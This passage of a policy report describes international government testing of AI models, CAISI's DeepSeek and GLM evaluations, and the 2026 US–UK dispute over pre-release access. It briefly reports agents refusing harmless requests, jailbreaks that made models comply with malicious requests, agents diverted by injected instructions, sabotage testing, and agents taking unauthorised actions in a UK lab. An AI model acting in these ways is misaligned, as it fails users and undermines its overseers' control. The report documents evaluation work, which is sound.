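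In English, the agents passed about 40 percent of the tasks, slightly more than in the other languages overall. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also counted it as a failure when an agent refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not operate the tools, so not every failure was dangerous. The paper recommended recording more than a pass or a fail, so that testers can tell an unsafe agent from an incompetent one. The two automated graders again did poorly, and their verdicts differed from people's in about 23 and 28 percent of cases.

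Britain led the part on hacking and ran the tests with Australia and the European Union's AI Office. Each varied different settings to see which affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use made almost no difference. Faults in the simulated computers were more worrying, because agents ran into them in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. A tester who did not read the logs could mistake such a fault for a lack of ability and underestimate the model.

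The participants did not name any of the models. Most were open, but one of the two agents in the fraud and leaks part ran on a closed model. The British account mentions no early access to that model, so this exercise does not appear to have been a pre-deployment test either.

| Test | Models | Public before the test? | Who ran the tests | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Britain, United States | Ran its own tests |
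| o1, 2024 | o1 | No | Britain, United States | Ran its own tests |
| First exercise, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Britain, Singapore, United States | Joint leader |
| Second exercise, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Yes | Mainly Singapore and Britain | Input and analysis on hacking |
| Third exercise, July 2025 | Unnamed | Open models yes, closed model not stated | Mainly Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU | None listed |

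### Did the United States take part after the first exercise?

The United States had a small role in the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), published at the time, credits the Americans with "input and analysis" on the hacking tests. The version prepared for the Paris summit, which has the same title and year, also credits them. But Vij and colleagues omit the United States from their list of participants, as does Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

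The United States' role in the third exercise is less certain. Neither Seah and colleagues nor the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), lists the country. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, which would be the Network's whole membership, but the reports themselves name only nine participants. The Japanese institute may have counted members rather than participants.

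Vance's speech cannot explain the small American role in the second exercise, because the Network published its results the day before he spoke. The change of administration three weeks earlier might have affected the final stages. A more ordinary explanation is that the work needed people who could translate and judge answers in nine languages besides English, and other members supplied them. A political explanation is more plausible for the third exercise, when the new administration had been in office for six months. Still, the United States remained a member, and its absence from a list is not evidence that it refused to take part.

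### A new name and an American explanation

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology presented the renaming as a new focus on the science of measurement, which would increase public trust and so help people adopt AI. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. The work changed less, since the Network had concentrated on methods from its first exercise.

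The US center hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent agency, NIST, later wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the center took part because it wanted practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST added that the center would continue to advocate for American interests and that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the center's efforts.

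This fits the center's mandate to seek American dominance of international standards. It also gives the United States a reason to share its methods, even if it does not want to share results, because countries that adopt those methods will measure models as it does. The other members also gain from tests they can compare, so the aim is not necessarily bad for them.

The consensus covered fairly basic matters. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, and should consider different languages and cultures. They did not settle how much to disclose when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a later proposal from Canada's institute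 that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as weapons and hacking datasets or details of successful jailbreaks.

### The best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presented its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, who test models that others have built, and it draws heavily on guidance from NIST.

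One of its recommendations is to keep the questions used to improve a test separate from those used for the final score. Suppose an evaluator has 100 chemistry questions. Following the members' rule of thumb, she tries out the model on three, uses 75 to find the instructions that work best, and does not look at the other 22 until the end. After many attempts, the model answers 60 of the 75 correctly, or 80 percent, but only 14 of the 22 unseen questions, or about 64 percent. She should report the second figure, because she chose the instructions to suit the 75 questions and they may work less well on others. With only 22 questions, part of the drop could also be chance, so she should report the uncertainty as well.

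British and American testers had already used a separate set of tasks for adjustments when they examined Claude and o1. The advice addresses part of the problem from the Network's first exercise, where one team had put more effort into its instructions than the others.

The document covers only a small part of government testing. It excludes tests of safeguards, agents and whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, although further guidance on agents is planned. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which had been one of the members' priorities in 2024. Two governments could therefore follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

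### Whether governments rely on one another's results

Britain and the United States were still testing models together in July 2026. The AI Security Institute and the US center published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. By publishing a shared finding about a named model, they went further than the Network's later exercises. But both institutes had orders to examine foreign models, so the assessment does not show that either would have accepted the other's result without taking part in the testing.

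The published accounts of the joint tests do not describe any government cancelling its own test because an ally had already done the work, or restricting a model solely on an ally's findings. Either decision would be better evidence of reliance. In the second exercise, Australia and Japan repeated some of Singapore's tests, but they did so to study the effect of different computing set-ups, not because they distrusted Singapore. Membership of the Network also gave no government a right to examine an unreleased model. This limit became important in 2026, when access to American models came into dispute.

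## National tests and the 2026 dispute over access to American models

The UK institute and the US center were both ordered in 2025 to examine foreign models, and each has since tested Chinese models by itself. Neither needed permission, because the Chinese developers had published those models for anyone to download. Britain's access to the leading American models depended on their developers. In September 2026, the White House asked two of those developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their tests.

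### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US center, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the center to study leading Chinese models. The testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the center had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

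The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. The models differed far more in their safeguards. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

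The center also found that one American model cost 35 percent less than V3.1 for similar performance, and that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results cannot show that, because DeepSeek was the only foreign developer the center had tested.

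The center's next DeepSeek evaluation was less favorable to American companies. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas by DeepSeek's own figures it matched models only two months old. The center had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some non-public ones, which makes its estimate more credible than the developer's. But the center also found that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Lutnick's order to promote American AI evidently did not stop the center from publishing a result that favored a Chinese rival.

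### The British comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, the UK institute, known as AISI, studied the narrower question of how long defenders have between the release of a closed model with strong hacking skills and that of an equally skilled open one, whose safeguards anyone can remove. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

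In the first part, the models had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. In the second, they had to attack simulated computer networks without human help. Attacking one of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers ran each model on it ten times.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. The institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long series of steps. The institute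 also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The American and British estimates for the same two models can be compared:

| Tester | Model | What it measured | Similar American model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| UK institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
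| US center | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| US center | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK institute | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK institute | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

The American and British governments used largely different tests of GLM-5.2's hacking skills and reached the same answer, which is good evidence that the answer is right. Their figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by three months, mostly because the Americans averaged over five fields. A minister who had seen only the American figure might think there was more time to prepare for attacks than the British figure suggests.

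These national tests still relied on some shared methods. The US center used Inspect, free testing software written by the UK institute, for part of its work.

### Why an open model is easier to test

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer cannot take it back. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, repeat a test as often as necessary and alter the model to see what it does without its safeguards.

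For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's agreement. It tested the American models through online services. To measure their full abilities, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so CAISI needed the developers' help.

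The center tested a downloaded copy and warned that Z.ai's own online service, which many people use, might give different results, especially on security.

The most capable models in the UK institute's hacking tests have always been closed, so Britain can examine a leading Chinese open model more freely than the best model from the United States, its closest ally.

### Washington takes more control over releases

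Until the summer of 2026, American companies decided for themselves who could use their unreleased or restricted models. In June, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the government claimed that a jailbreak made the models risky, and Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered American officials more early access to end the restrictions. The US government thus gained this access through its power over exports, which no deploying country has.

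In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was choosing which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Its two sources were anonymous. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, programmes that gave selected partners their strongest models for cybersecurity work. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6.

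A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists needed government approval, although the White House called participation voluntary. Both accounts could be accurate, because the government could approve a list of users without approving the release itself. Even if participation was voluntary, a company that had just lost its foreign customers for several weeks would probably hesitate to refuse a government request.

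The administration completed a framework for testing new models by early August, under an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, the government would invite, but not require, developers to let it measure their models' hacking abilities before wider release. The tests covered only cybersecurity, while the UK institute studies a much wider range of subjects.

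### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic had worked closely with British testers until then. The AI Security Institute had examined pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without having given the model to the institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had access.

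British officials privately feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, but the government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The spokesperson said of the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone".

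On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. The next day, a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

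A senior administration official told Politico that the request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official gave a second reason, "because they’re American companies", and called the request American policy for every new frontier model. That second reason would apply equally to a Japanese or Canadian tester, but the request Politico described concerned only Britain.

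It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The launch came more than three weeks before Politico's story, and Anthropic never publicly explained its decision. But in its announcement, Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to include international partners, which suggests that officials were already involved. The British test of GPT-6 Astra at about the same time makes a total ban unlikely, though American agencies may have finished testing that model first.

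The request affected more than one model by the time it became public. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated these as the models the White House meant and described the news as the institute's second setback that month.

### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. Reuters reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that American developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the White House. It interpreted this as a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

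In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credited the restored access to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. He also wrote that it covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither he nor Reuters reported whether American agencies would still test models first, or whether the UK institute then received Mythos 5.1.

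The reversal came 17 days after the request became public. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since the Telegraph's report came 40 days after that model's launch. The British government had regained access by persuasion, and the White House could still make the same request again.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December the UK institute published results for two of OpenAI's most capable models. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and security specialists had reviewed it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. National testing had a practical benefit here because officials could turn a finding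 about a foreign model directly into advice for British organisations.

The institute had early access to GPT-6 Astra, as the Cabinet Office had said in September. The evidence for early access to GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers used versions with the cyber safeguards disabled, but does not say when OpenAI supplied them. Testers need the developer's cooperation to get such versions, but the developer can also provide them after release.

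The tests suggest that OpenAI was cooperating with Britain again after the September dispute, because GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the models involved. All three models in the study came from OpenAI, so the tests are not evidence about Anthropic.

### For and against letting the home country go first

The White House's security argument has some merit. If a new model can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software, the first government to test it can start repairing its own systems before the model spreads. Each additional organisation with access is also another place where an attacker might learn what the model can do. A short American head start would do Britain little harm if British testers still had time to examine the model before release.

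The Bletchley statement also gives some support to testing by a model's home country, but its participants planned to share the results with countries where the model would be deployed. Politico reported that the White House's request delayed British access, and it reported no offer to share American findings in return.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thought more restrictions would follow. He argued that Washington sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led group of institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested instead that Britain's regulation of online speech had lost it goodwill.

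The main objection to waiting for American agencies to finish testing is that they may finish just before launch, leaving British testers no time to find problems that the developer could still fix. British testers may also find problems that the Americans miss. In August the UK institute caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more overall capacity than the US center.

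The center's lack of a leader and its duty to resist foreign regulation were further reasons for caution. Khanna (2026) complained about the vacancy in an August letter to the Commerce Department, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the duty under the center's newest name.

The case for British independence is weaker on hacking than on other subjects, because the American framework covers hacking. Britain also wants to know about chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and the August framework would not necessarily produce findings on those.

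### Advice to the UK institute

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) advised the institute to depend less on early access to models. They pointed out that it has no legal power to make companies share them, and argued that it can no longer take its privileged position for granted.

They suggested that the institute help build a British industry of private AI testers, which would require ministers to widen its mandate. The institute would keep developing Inspect and help the government set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could then certify firms that met those requirements. They also wanted the institute to do more research, for example on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, but warned against taking on so much that it overstretched its technical staff.

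This would make the institute useful even in a year when no American company cooperated. It would not replace early access, because a certified British firm, like the institute, would need a developer's consent to test an unreleased closed model.

### Could governments demand access by law?

After the Mythos 5.1 episode, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety tests compulsory. In October, Narayan planned a more modest change, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would require companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. The amendment would not help the institute obtain a model.

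Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission a power that Britain lacks, to evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. From August 2026, it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

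The act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is doubtful that it could be used to obtain a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. A British law tied to sales in Britain would have the same gap, and an American developer could respond to either law by delaying its European launch.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September 2026 but did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. ENISA had needed months of talks to get access, which suggests that it obtained the model by negotiation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access, but ENISA cannot.
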